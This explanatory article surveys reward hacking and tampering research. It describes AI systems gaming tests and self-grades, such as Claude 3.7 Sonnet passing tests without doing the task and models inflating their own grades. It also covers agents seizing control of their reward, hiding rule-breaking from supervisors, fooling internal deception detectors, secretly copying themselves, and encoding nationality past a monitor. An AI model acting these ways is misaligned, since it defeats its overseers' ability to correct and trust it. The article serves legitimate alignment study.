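5. *The agent's possible actions include some that would give it lasting control of its reward.* People would switch off a robot that covered its camera, so an agent with long-term goals would first have to make sure they couldn't. Cohen thinks it would use all available resources to protect its reward, because it could always make a loss slightly less likely. He suggests that a secure enclosure could make this impossible. The agent would communicate only by text with a person locked in with it, and would care only about rewards received before that person left.

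6. *It can defeat less capable opponents when winning is possible.* The interviewers objected that taking over the world is very hard, as groups of people have found, and that other AI systems could stand guard. Cohen replies that guards who also maximise reward would accept an offer of maximum reward forever. This reply doesn't apply to guards with a different kind of goal.

The first four assumptions are enough to make the agent try the picture, but a catastrophe also requires the last two. The Decoder's account of the paper concludes that humanity would probably not survive the release of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions, and Cohen presents the argument as a way to make disagreements about them explicit. Whether ordinary training produces agents that pursue reward at all is a further question.

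An agent with a fixed reward function over states avoids the argument because it doesn't treat the reward signal as evidence about its goal, but someone has to supply that function. Cohen argues that learning the goal from human behaviour has a similar problem. The agent might conclude that people act to bring about good results, or that they act so that the machine records human-like actions, and the recorded data would fit either conclusion.

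### Checking an experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies current-reward-function optimisation to training. Its method, MCVL, checks whether learning from a new experience would make the agent behave worse by its present standards.

The agent has a reward model and a value function, both learned from earlier experience. When it takes an action, it compares the reward it receives with the one its reward model predicted. If they are close, it stores the experience and learns from it as usual. If they differ, it trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one on the stored experience alone and the other with the new experience included. The agent then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps in a model of the environment and scores each by its predicted rewards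 plus a final value. It uses its current reward model and value function for this scoring and keeps them fixed during the comparison.

It accepts the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

For example, the sorting robot might cover its camera by accident and receive a reward of 10 when it expected 0. The copy that learns from this would cover the camera every day and leave the bin empty, which the present reward model scores at 0. The copy that doesn't learn from it would keep sorting and score 8 a day, so the robot discards the experience.

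The copies need many training steps. The check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update. A policy changes its behaviour only after the value function has started to favour the new behaviour, and by then the reward model favours it too. Replacing the reward of a rejected experience with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding the experience, because the penalties discouraged the copies from learning the bad behaviour and the check could no longer detect it.

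They tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a source of misleading reward.

| Environment | Intended task | Source of misleading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5, which the agent can press repeatedly while moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | The penalty for crossing applies only when a supervisor is present |
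| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of an arm to a target | A hidden spot that pays 50 if the tip stays there for 15 steps |
| Ant | Walk forward | A simulated sensor fault that rewards hard impacts at speed |
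| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A simulated sensor fault that rewards keeping the front low at speed |

The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the misleading rewards. Across ten runs of each task, MCVL achieved about the same true performance as an agent trained on the true reward.

### The guarantee and the data it needs

MCVL accepts an experience if the copy that learned from it has an estimated return at least as high as the other copy's. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, MCVL is guaranteed to reject any experience that would reduce the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and to accept any that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The margin is $2\varepsilon$ because one estimate may be too high by $\varepsilon$ and the other too low by $\varepsilon$.

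If the reward model's largest error is $\varepsilon_R$, the value function's largest error is $\varepsilon_Q$ and the environment model is exact, then

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q$$

The grid worlds used $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, which makes the limit $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. With a reward error of 0.05 and a value error of 1, $\varepsilon$ is 1.0, so MCVL could accept an experience that lowers the true return by 2. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real gap to be smaller, because the same estimator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel. But the guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

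A small $\varepsilon$ also requires the reward model to be accurate about tampering, even though its training data may include none. MCVL therefore starts from experiences that contain no reward hacking. For the grid worlds, these came from safe versions with the source of misleading reward removed. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they rarely trigger the false bonuses. In Box Moving, every run avoided hacking after 300 steps of training in the safe version, but without that training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm. Cohen's argument would predict this, since an agent with no clean data has no basis for telling the task from the misleading reward.

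Much of the method's success may come from the clean data. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method that fits a reward model to the clean data, freezes it and trains on its predictions without checking anything. This matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where 9 of 10 runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and true performance collapsed. The check is therefore most useful when the clean data leave gaps in the reward model.

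Opryshko and colleagues also considered penalising the agent for departing from a safe policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength would have made the best honest policy preferable to both the safe policy and the hacking one. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the details. MCVL avoids this trade-off, but it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also can't correct a reward model that is wrong from the start. If the model had already learned to value the targets in CoastRunners, MCVL would accept experiences that lead the boat to circle in the lagoon.

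Tomato Watering again shows why it matters whether a reward model scores images or states. An agent that steps on the bucket sees watered tomatoes everywhere. If its environment model predicts these observations, the reward model scores them highly and MCVL's check approves the experience. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. They compare this to a person wearing a virtual-reality headset who still knows where they are. MCVL also worked with a learned environment model in Box Moving, but the other tests used the environment's true dynamics. A robot that learned about the world only through its camera would have to build its own model of what is really there, not just what the camera shows.

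## Whether agents trained on reward come to pursue reward

Cohen's argument about the covered camera concerns an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible, but training on reward may not produce such an agent. A robot rewarded during training for sorting rubbish might learn to pursue the reward, the sorted rubbish, or something else that happened to accompany both.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value their reward signal for its own sake. Turner also argues that people should think of a reward function as a schedule for changing the agent, not as a statement of how good each outcome is. Designers sometimes use reward this way already. For example, DreamerV3 received a reward for its first plank in Minecraft, although its designers wanted diamonds.

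Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The sorting robot would qualify if it chose a reward of 10 with an empty bin over a full bin with no reward. This definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

### Turner's argument

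Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. While an agent works, most of those computations concern the task itself. If the task is to collect rubbish, for example, they concern where the rubbish is and how to pick it up. Training therefore strengthens these computations, and the agent comes to pursue completion of the task.

Turner illustrates this with someone eating pizza with friends. Thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" led to the first bite, so the reward from the pizza's taste strengthens them. The reward would also strengthen the thought "this pizza will be rewarding", but only if the person had that thought. Turner accepts that someone who often acted on such thoughts could come to pursue reward for its own sake.

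Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward. It can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often and sort less. If its goal is already to sort rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. It would behave like the agents in the previous section that protect their present reward function, although nobody designed it to. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such an agent might still seize the button to stop people from changing its aims, which would be dangerous even though the agent isn't pursuing the reward.

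Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. This is a reply to the common objection that agents selected for high reward should come to want it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

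There are also theorems that guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest return. But these theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which a real robot can't do without destroying itself. The sorting robot shows how much this matters. Suppose its policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and covers the camera with probability $q=\sigma(\theta)$. Covering earns 10 and sorting earns 8, so with a step size of 1 the average policy-gradient update is

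$$\Delta\theta = q(1-q)(10-8) = 2q(1-q)$$

The robot comes to cover the camera half the time after about 50 average updates if $q$ starts at 1%, and after about 500,000 if $q$ starts at one in a million. A real robot starting at the lower probability would almost certainly spend its first 1,000 days sorting, so its updates over that time would never include the reward of 10.

The argument is weaker when training covers many different tasks, because computations about sorting would help with only some of them, while "do whatever earns reward" would help with all. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, but noted that broad training also selects for carrying out the tasks themselves.

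### When reward can become the aim

Turner clarified in a 2023 note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast reward does pursue reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI and for any system whose skill comes mostly from explicit search on reward, but not for AlphaZero, which relies heavily on a learned value network to judge positions.

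Critics respond that the exception covers the agents that matter most. People plan with models of the world when they make important decisions, and highly capable agents will probably do so too. Model-free training can also produce a planner inside a policy, as the Sokoban agent DRC shows, so the choice of training algorithm doesn't determine how the trained agent makes decisions. But DRC's plans were about boxes and squares, so a policy that plans may have learned to plan for the task and not for reward.

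Mistakes in grading create another route to reward-seeking. Turner's comparison of reward, goal and red object assumes that all three always occur together in training. Suppose a program checks an agent's answers to 100 problems, and on five of them rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one. Training favours an agent that works out what the program will accept, because it can earn 100, while an agent that tries to solve the problems earns at most 95. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable agent would learn to pursue only the task when its grader makes mistakes. But the agent could earn all 100 by pursuing the goal of having its answers accepted, without any interest in the reward that follows.

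Language models also weaken Turner's second premise. A robot trained from scratch learns about rubbish long before it could learn anything about reward, but a language model learns about reward, and about machines that pursue it, from text before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can then occur early in reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen them. Turner has since withdrawn his argument that such thoughts would come too late, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

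### Plans judged by a learned critic

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes the human brain as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, and considers future AI that works in a similar way. When such an agent thinks of a plan, its critic judges how good it is. The actual reward arrives only after the agent acts, and then changes the critic.

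Suppose the sorting robot's critic has learned to value full bins, and values a day of sorting at 8. When the robot evaluates a plan to cover the camera, the critic values it at 0, because the imagined bin is empty and the critic's training data has no examples of covering the camera leading to reward. The robot rejects the plan, so it never learns that the plan would have earned 10.

The outcome changes if a picture falls over the lens by accident and the robot receives a reward of 10. If each experience moves the critic's estimate halfway towards the reward received, its estimate for covering the camera rises from 0 to 5 after the first accident, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. That is more than sorting is worth, so the robot starts covering the camera deliberately. Byrnes compares this to addiction, in which someone may crave a drug after trying it, but not merely from understanding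 how it works.

Byrnes and Cohen therefore disagree about what an agent does with knowledge of its reward mechanism. A planner that forecasts the reward signal could work out from a wiring diagram that covering the camera earns a reward of 10, and it would immediately give that plan a higher score. Byrnes's agent could make the same inference and expect the same reward from covering the camera, but it would not find that outcome more attractive. Which account is right depends on how the critic generalises. An agent whose critic takes predicted reward as an input would behave more like Cohen's planner.

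The agent that Byrnes describes can still be dangerous. If it earned reward whenever someone pressed a red button on the wall, it would probably want the button pressed and might seize control of the button. It would not necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button. One objection is that a slightly more capable agent might shift its attention from the button to the wire, and then to the reward itself. Byrnes replies that an agent that values the pressed button would see short-circuiting the wire as destroying something good.

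### The person who refuses a drug

A critic's evaluations can match the reward throughout training but not in a new situation. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward remains competent in a new situation but pursues an aim that matched the reward only during training. Reward hacking under a faulty reward function is different because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour.

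Byrnes's main example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person decides against taking it, based on learned values, before any reward arrives. People with an addiction sometimes go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. They change what they will find rewarding to match their values.

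Most people would call this good judgment. It counts as misgeneralisation only to a designer who wanted the brain to maximise its reward signal. But a programmer who wrote a reward function for an AI is in that designer's position, and would have trouble predicting how an agent would behave if it could edit the function to match its own values.

The drug example doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because addiction usually brings illness, withdrawal and lost friendships, and a person who correctly forecast total future reward might refuse the drug to avoid them. A better test is a machine that provides a lifetime of pleasant experiences with no later harm. Many people say they would refuse it, which suggests that they want something other than pleasure. Someone who thinks people seek reward can reply that they refuse because they vividly imagine the family they would leave behind, and so predict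 a strongly negative reward. Evolution may also have given people attachments to the outside world that learning from reward alone would not produce. The drug example shows that an agent shaped by reward can refuse a large reward, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent would.

In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares reward to light on the retina, which a person uses to find out how far away an object is. On this view, someone could discount the pleasure of a drug much as they discount an optical illusion. Like the agents in the previous section that treat feedback as evidence about an unknown reward function, such a mind needs some way to tell which signals are misleading.

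### Rewards for an "era of experience"

These questions affect how people might build future agents. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. David Silver helped create AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the safety case in their proposal. Agents in continuous contact with the world could notice unintended consequences and adjust. Developers could refine reward functions using feedback from users. Some real-world processes, such as medical studies, would also limit how fast the agents could advance.

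Byrnes interprets the feedback plan as a reward with adjustable weights, though he isn't certain that this is what Silver and Sutton mean:

$$r = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is something measurable in the world, such as a company's profits or a user's body mass index. A second, smaller learning system sets the weights $w_i$ according to whether the user reports being satisfied. The main agent then learns to maximise $r$. For example, if a user complains that a fitness assistant is exhausting them, the smaller system might give more weight to sleep and less to exercise.

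Changing the weights could correct a reward that emphasises the wrong thing, but Byrnes objects that it can't help if every available weighting rewards dangerous behaviour. Suppose the fitness assistant learns from a wristband. Good coaching produces readings of 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep a day, while tampering with the wristband produces 20,000 steps and 8 hours. Tampering scores higher than coaching for any positive weights, so to fix the problem, the user would have to notice the tampering and the developers would have to add another measurement.

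Developers already fix many problems in this way. When the CoastRunners boat circled in a lagoon, they could have changed the reward or removed the targets, then retrained the agent. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to support increasingly profitable products, until agents plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as obstacles. An agent that wanted the false readings would have a reason to hide them if it expected people to correct it for wanting them.

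Continuous learning doesn't remove this problem. An agent can adjust to an unintended consequence only if its reward or critic registers the consequence as bad, and a later correction can't undo an irreversible action. Slow medical studies would limit how quickly an agent learns medicine, but they wouldn't stop it from carrying out plans that need no new medical knowledge.

Rewarding only short-term results would give an agent less reason to make long-term plans against its developers. Approval-based choice also limits what an agent can gain from such plans. But long-term planning is one of the main attractions of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, and Byrnes thinks general AI probably needs it. He believes a safe reward function probably exists but says no one has found one.

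### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes's objection extends beyond Silver and Sutton's plan to reward functions he calls "behaviourist", which depend only on what the agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Examples include the score in a video game and a reward model that rates a language model's answers. He argues that such rewards teach an agent to avoid being caught breaking rules, because the agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for being caught lying.

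Suppose an agent has 100 chances to break a rule, and a supervisor is watching in 95 of them. The agent gains 1 each time it gets away with breaking the rule and loses 10 each time the supervisor catches it.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 |
| Always break the rule | 5 − 950 = −945 |
| Break the rule only when nobody is watching | 5 |

Better supervision reduces the last figure, but the sneaky policy still gets more reward than the honest one unless the supervisor catches every violation. However, the agent can follow the sneaky policy only if it can tell when nobody is watching. If it believes with probability $p$ that it is unobserved, breaking the rule increases its expected reward only when $p > 10(1-p)$, or $p$ is above about 91%.

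Developers could keep $p$ low with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that they secretly monitor. Byrnes recommends using honeypots as a check but doesn't expect them to change what an agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes may still leave if the guards disappear and the front door is open, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

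Byrnes is especially concerned that an agent might secretly copy itself to computers outside its developers' control. The copy could then gather money and other resources, which would help it raise almost any reward. He concedes that training often fails to find the most rewarding strategy, so an agent with this incentive might not act on it. Still, he expects a sufficiently capable agent to generalise from small successes at avoiding detection to much larger ones.

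Other readers of the essay dispute that step. One points out that each reward covers actions over a limited period, so training should encourage a secret bid for power only if it increases reward within that period. On this view, Byrnes should conclude that these rewards might produce scheming, not that they certainly will. Byrnes answers that the kind of agent he has in mind can judge plans that run far longer than its training. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan even though carrying it out has not yet brought him any reward.

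The same reader argues that AI systems which help people supervise don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the calculation above, that means keeping the agent's confidence that it will escape detection below 91%. Each trustworthy system could then help supervise a slightly more capable one. Byrnes replies that he is asking whether the agent would break the rules if it were sure of escaping detection, not whether it will get the chance. In the calculation, supervision can keep the agent from acting, but breaking the rule unseen still earns 1. Both points can be true, in which case developers who rely on supervision would have to keep it ahead of the agent's ability to tell when it will fail.

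Byrnes notes that reinforcement learning can easily learn exceptions, so an agent may learn "don't lie unless nobody will detect it" rather than the simpler rule "don't lie". An agent playing Pac-Man, for example, learns to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. A preference for simple rules might matter if training provided no evidence about undetected lies, but he expects that an agent will sometimes lie successfully during training.

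Another reader suggests making the reward function cautious by subtracting several standard deviations of uncertainty from its estimate, which would penalise plans with poorly understood consequences. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is sound. The cautious ensemble in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments often failed because its scorers made the same mistakes.

### Rewards that read internal states

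Byrnes proposes studying rewards that depend partly on what is happening inside the agent. Some reinforcement-learning systems already use such a reward, a curiosity bonus for encountering things the agent didn't predict. Two agents can take the same action in the same place and receive different bonuses because one knows more. But curiosity doesn't make an agent honest, and Byrnes thinks it makes the problem harder.

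He is more interested in human social instincts. In his account, circuits in the brain roughly detect what a person is thinking about and use this to produce reward, so a person can feel bad about a lie that nobody will discover. An artificial version might read the activity of an agent's network and reduce the agent's reward when it is considering deception, even if its visible behaviour is perfect.

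The agent might learn to fool this system too. A reader of Byrnes's essay points out that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" also describes an agent that learns to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Training would reward any change in its network that hid deception from the detector, just as it rewards behaviour that hides deception from a supervisor. Byrnes partly agrees and says he has not yet explained exactly why his argument would fail for some rewards of this kind.

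In future work, researchers could build toy environments that contain information an agent should not use, much as a programming agent may see the tests used to judge its work. They could penalise internal activity correlated with misbehaviour at the start of training, then measure how quickly agents learn to misbehave anyway. This would show whether reading internal states prevents deception or only delays it.

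### Language models that grade themselves

Language models provide some direct evidence about reward tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when a model's reward is a grade it gives itself. "Wireheading" is another name for manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

They first prove that the best policy for an agent in this position is to manipulate its reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulative action $a_w$ is always available and earns 1, and an honest action $a$ has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$. The agent could manipulate at every step, or take one honest action first and manipulate from then on. Both plans earn the maximum from the second step onwards, so they differ only in the first reward. Choosing the honest action therefore lowers the agent's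 expected return by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. The proof is about the best possible policy, though, and Turner argues that training may not find it.

Africa and Ting therefore trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarised news articles in one sentence. They ran three versions of the training. In the control version, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, the model's own grade was the reward.

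When Llama graded itself on the summarisation task and the grade was its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, where the grade was not the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the first version and 0.55 in the control. Because both versions used the same grading prompt, the difference of 0.37 is the best estimate of how much control over the reward added to grade inflation.

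The remaining 0.55 may be partly due to the scale used to measure the summaries' accuracy. Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that graded it highly would appear overconfident.

Grade inflation was smaller when the right answer was clear. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 with self-grading. In the honest version, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Mistral answered 75% of arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades, so learning to manipulate reward doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

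These experiments show that ordinary policy-gradient training can find a way to manipulate reward when the manipulation is easy, but not that the models came to pursue reward. A model could give itself a high grade by writing a number, so high grades were probably common from the start, whereas the robot had only a one-in-a-million chance of covering its camera. High grades led to high reward, so REINFORCE made them more likely. This is the process in Turner's first premise, and it doesn't require the model to understand that its grade controls its reward. To find out whether a model had come to pursue reward, researchers would have to offer it a new way of getting reward and see whether the model used it.

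Separating the grade from the reward removed the added inflation in these small models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its training reward. They tested only two models on three simple tasks, so their results don't show how larger models would behave.

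### Cheating on a task and wanting reward

Newer language models often learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Some of these models cheat. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes wrote code that passed its tests without performing the task. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, calls this a real example of reward-seeking. He agrees with Turner that an agent trained on reward need not pursue it, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

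Turner disagrees with this reading of the evidence. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to satisfy the test from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and he considers almost all known cases to be the first kind. The two can produce the same behavior, since a model trying to make its code pass and a model trying to get the resulting reward would both exploit a weak test.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it pursues reward. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, "reward" may loosely mean doing well, or the model may be repeating a pattern from texts about AI. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, such as keeping its present aims, or for its own sake. Only the last of these would contradict Turner's first claim.

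Attempts to produce more direct tampering have had limited success. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks in which the possible cheating became progressively more serious, to see whether it would then edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. This supports Turner's claim that training doesn't readily produce reward optimisers. But the experiment tested only one way of pursuing reward, and a model that pursued reward might still have left the function alone for other reasons.

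Byrnes thinks today's language models are poor evidence about the agents he fears, because the models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and training on human preferences limits how far they can move from that starting point. He expects problems to grow if reinforcement learning supplies more of their abilities. He notes that models trained on checkable answers have already lied and cheated, but so obviously that developers can see the behaviour and train against it. Removing these obvious cases provides little evidence about deception that developers would miss, which is what his argument is about.

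Turner has proposed a more demanding test. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to produce a system that, more than 70% of the time and across varied situations, chooses a higher reward signal over completing its task. The system would have to interfere with the signal itself, without having been instructed to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. Turner predicts that nobody will demonstrate such a system. Even a system that met these conditions might be imitating reward-seeking machines described in its training text. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with a model trained on text that contained nothing about AI.

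## Choosing actions without maximising predicted reward

An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward will act on its reward model's largest overestimates. Searching less hard for high-scoring actions and using ensembles of reward models limit this problem, and current-reward-function optimisation changes which function scores the actions, but all three methods still rank actions by predicted reward. Other decision rules give predicted reward less weight or don't use it.

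### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation uses no reward. The agent trains a policy on recorded behaviour, usually by adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An agent with a cloned policy samples actions from that policy instead of searching for a high score, so it has no tendency to find actions that a scorer overrates. This is why the cloned policy succeeded on Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, where hard search with human labels failed.

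The main drawback of imitation is that it limits skill. An agent that accurately copies an average driver will drive only about as well as that driver. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe far more often than an agent that only imitated the same recordings.

A copy can also do much worse than the original, because small mistakes lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of leaving its demonstrator's route at each step and never finds its way back. On average, it will be off the route for 0.5 steps of a 10-step task and 37 steps of a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the number of steps off the route by about 70.

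One remedy, DAgger, has the robot act and the demonstrator say what they would have done in the states it reached, then adds those answers to the training data. This teaches the robot to recover from its own mistakes. The demonstrator has to stay available, and their skill still limits the robot's, so imitation cannot teach it tasks that no demonstrator can do.

### Sampling from the top fraction

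An agent that uses quantilisation starts from a demonstrator's behaviour and tries to improve on it by a limited amount. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a reference distribution $p(a)$, such as the distribution of trades that human traders make, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the possible actions by predicted reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together have probability $q$ under $p(a)$, and draws one of them at random in proportion to $p(a)$. With $q=1$ it imitates the reference distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches maximising predicted reward over all actions with nonzero probability under $p(a)$.

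An action in the top fraction has probability $p(a)/q$, and any other action has probability zero, apart from one at the boundary that may be partly included. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and $Q(a)$ is the quantiliser's probability of taking it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

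With $q=0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference. If human traders cause a crash with one trade in a million, the quantiliser causes one with at most one trade in 10,000. The bound holds for every kind of harm, so the designers don't need to list the harms they are worried about.

A quantiliser achieves the highest predicted reward of any rule with this guarantee. To meet the bound for every possible harm, including one that only a single action causes, a rule must keep each action's probability at or below $p(a)/q$. A quantiliser maximises predicted reward under that cap by giving the best-scored actions as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-$N$ sampling has a similar bound. An action is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 draws as in one draw, so best-of-100 multiplies expected harm by at most 100.

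We can apply the rule to the earlier example. The scorer is right about ordinary candidates, which are worth 0 on average, but one candidate in 1,000 is strange, and the scorer gives it 10 when it is worth −5.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of taking a strange candidate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.002 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

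The quantiliser does much better than the reference at moderate values of $q$, but loses everything as $q$ approaches the share of strange candidates. A designer who doesn't know that share can't tell which values are safe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection in *MONA*, where they argue that it is hard to choose the fraction and to find the right reference distribution.

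The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If the agent quantilises separately at each of $T$ steps, a particular sequence of actions can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. With $q=0.01$, the factor is 100 after one step, 10,000 after two and a million after three, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain after three steps. This worst case arises only if the disaster depends on a top-scored action at every step.

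An agent can keep the factor at 100 by ranking whole plans and drawing once from the top 1%, but it can then choose only plans that the demonstrator might have carried out. If it instead divides the same factor evenly over ten separate steps, it can rule out only the worst-scored 37% of actions at each step. In both cases the agent is safer than a maximiser, but it can do little that its demonstrator would not.

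### Acting on an overseer's approval

In 2014 Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which take the action that an overseer would rate highest now. The overseer may consider the action's likely consequences, but the agent is not trying to bring about any later result.

A robot could get more reward by taping a picture over its camera lens than by sorting rubbish. An approval-directed robot would not do this, because an engineer who understood the plan would rate it badly. The first step, fetching the tape, looks innocent. An ordinary agent learns to fetch the tape because doing so leads to a high reward later, whereas an approval-directed agent fetches it only if the engineer sees some use for it.

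Farquhar and his colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The trained agent aims to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The optimisation is myopic because no later reward counts towards the present action. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. The agent can still carry out a long plan, provided that each step makes sense to the overseer.

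MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence its later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action sound good.

### What happened when researchers trained agents this way

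In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted one tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed.

Suppose the model can write ten copies of a trivial test that its code is sure to pass, or ten varied tests, of which its code will pass 70%. If all the tests are correct, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the varied ones with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. MONA credits both with 0.1, because how the code does in the second step doesn't count towards the tests written in the first, so the model has no reason to prefer the trivial tests.

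Ordinary training produced repeated trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote ten tests that all used the same already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, and they believe this affected what it learned. MONA's reward in this task doesn't favour varied tests either, so the result probably depended in part on habits the model already had.

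The second experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct label always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

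The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, whose applications were always labelled as rejected, more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

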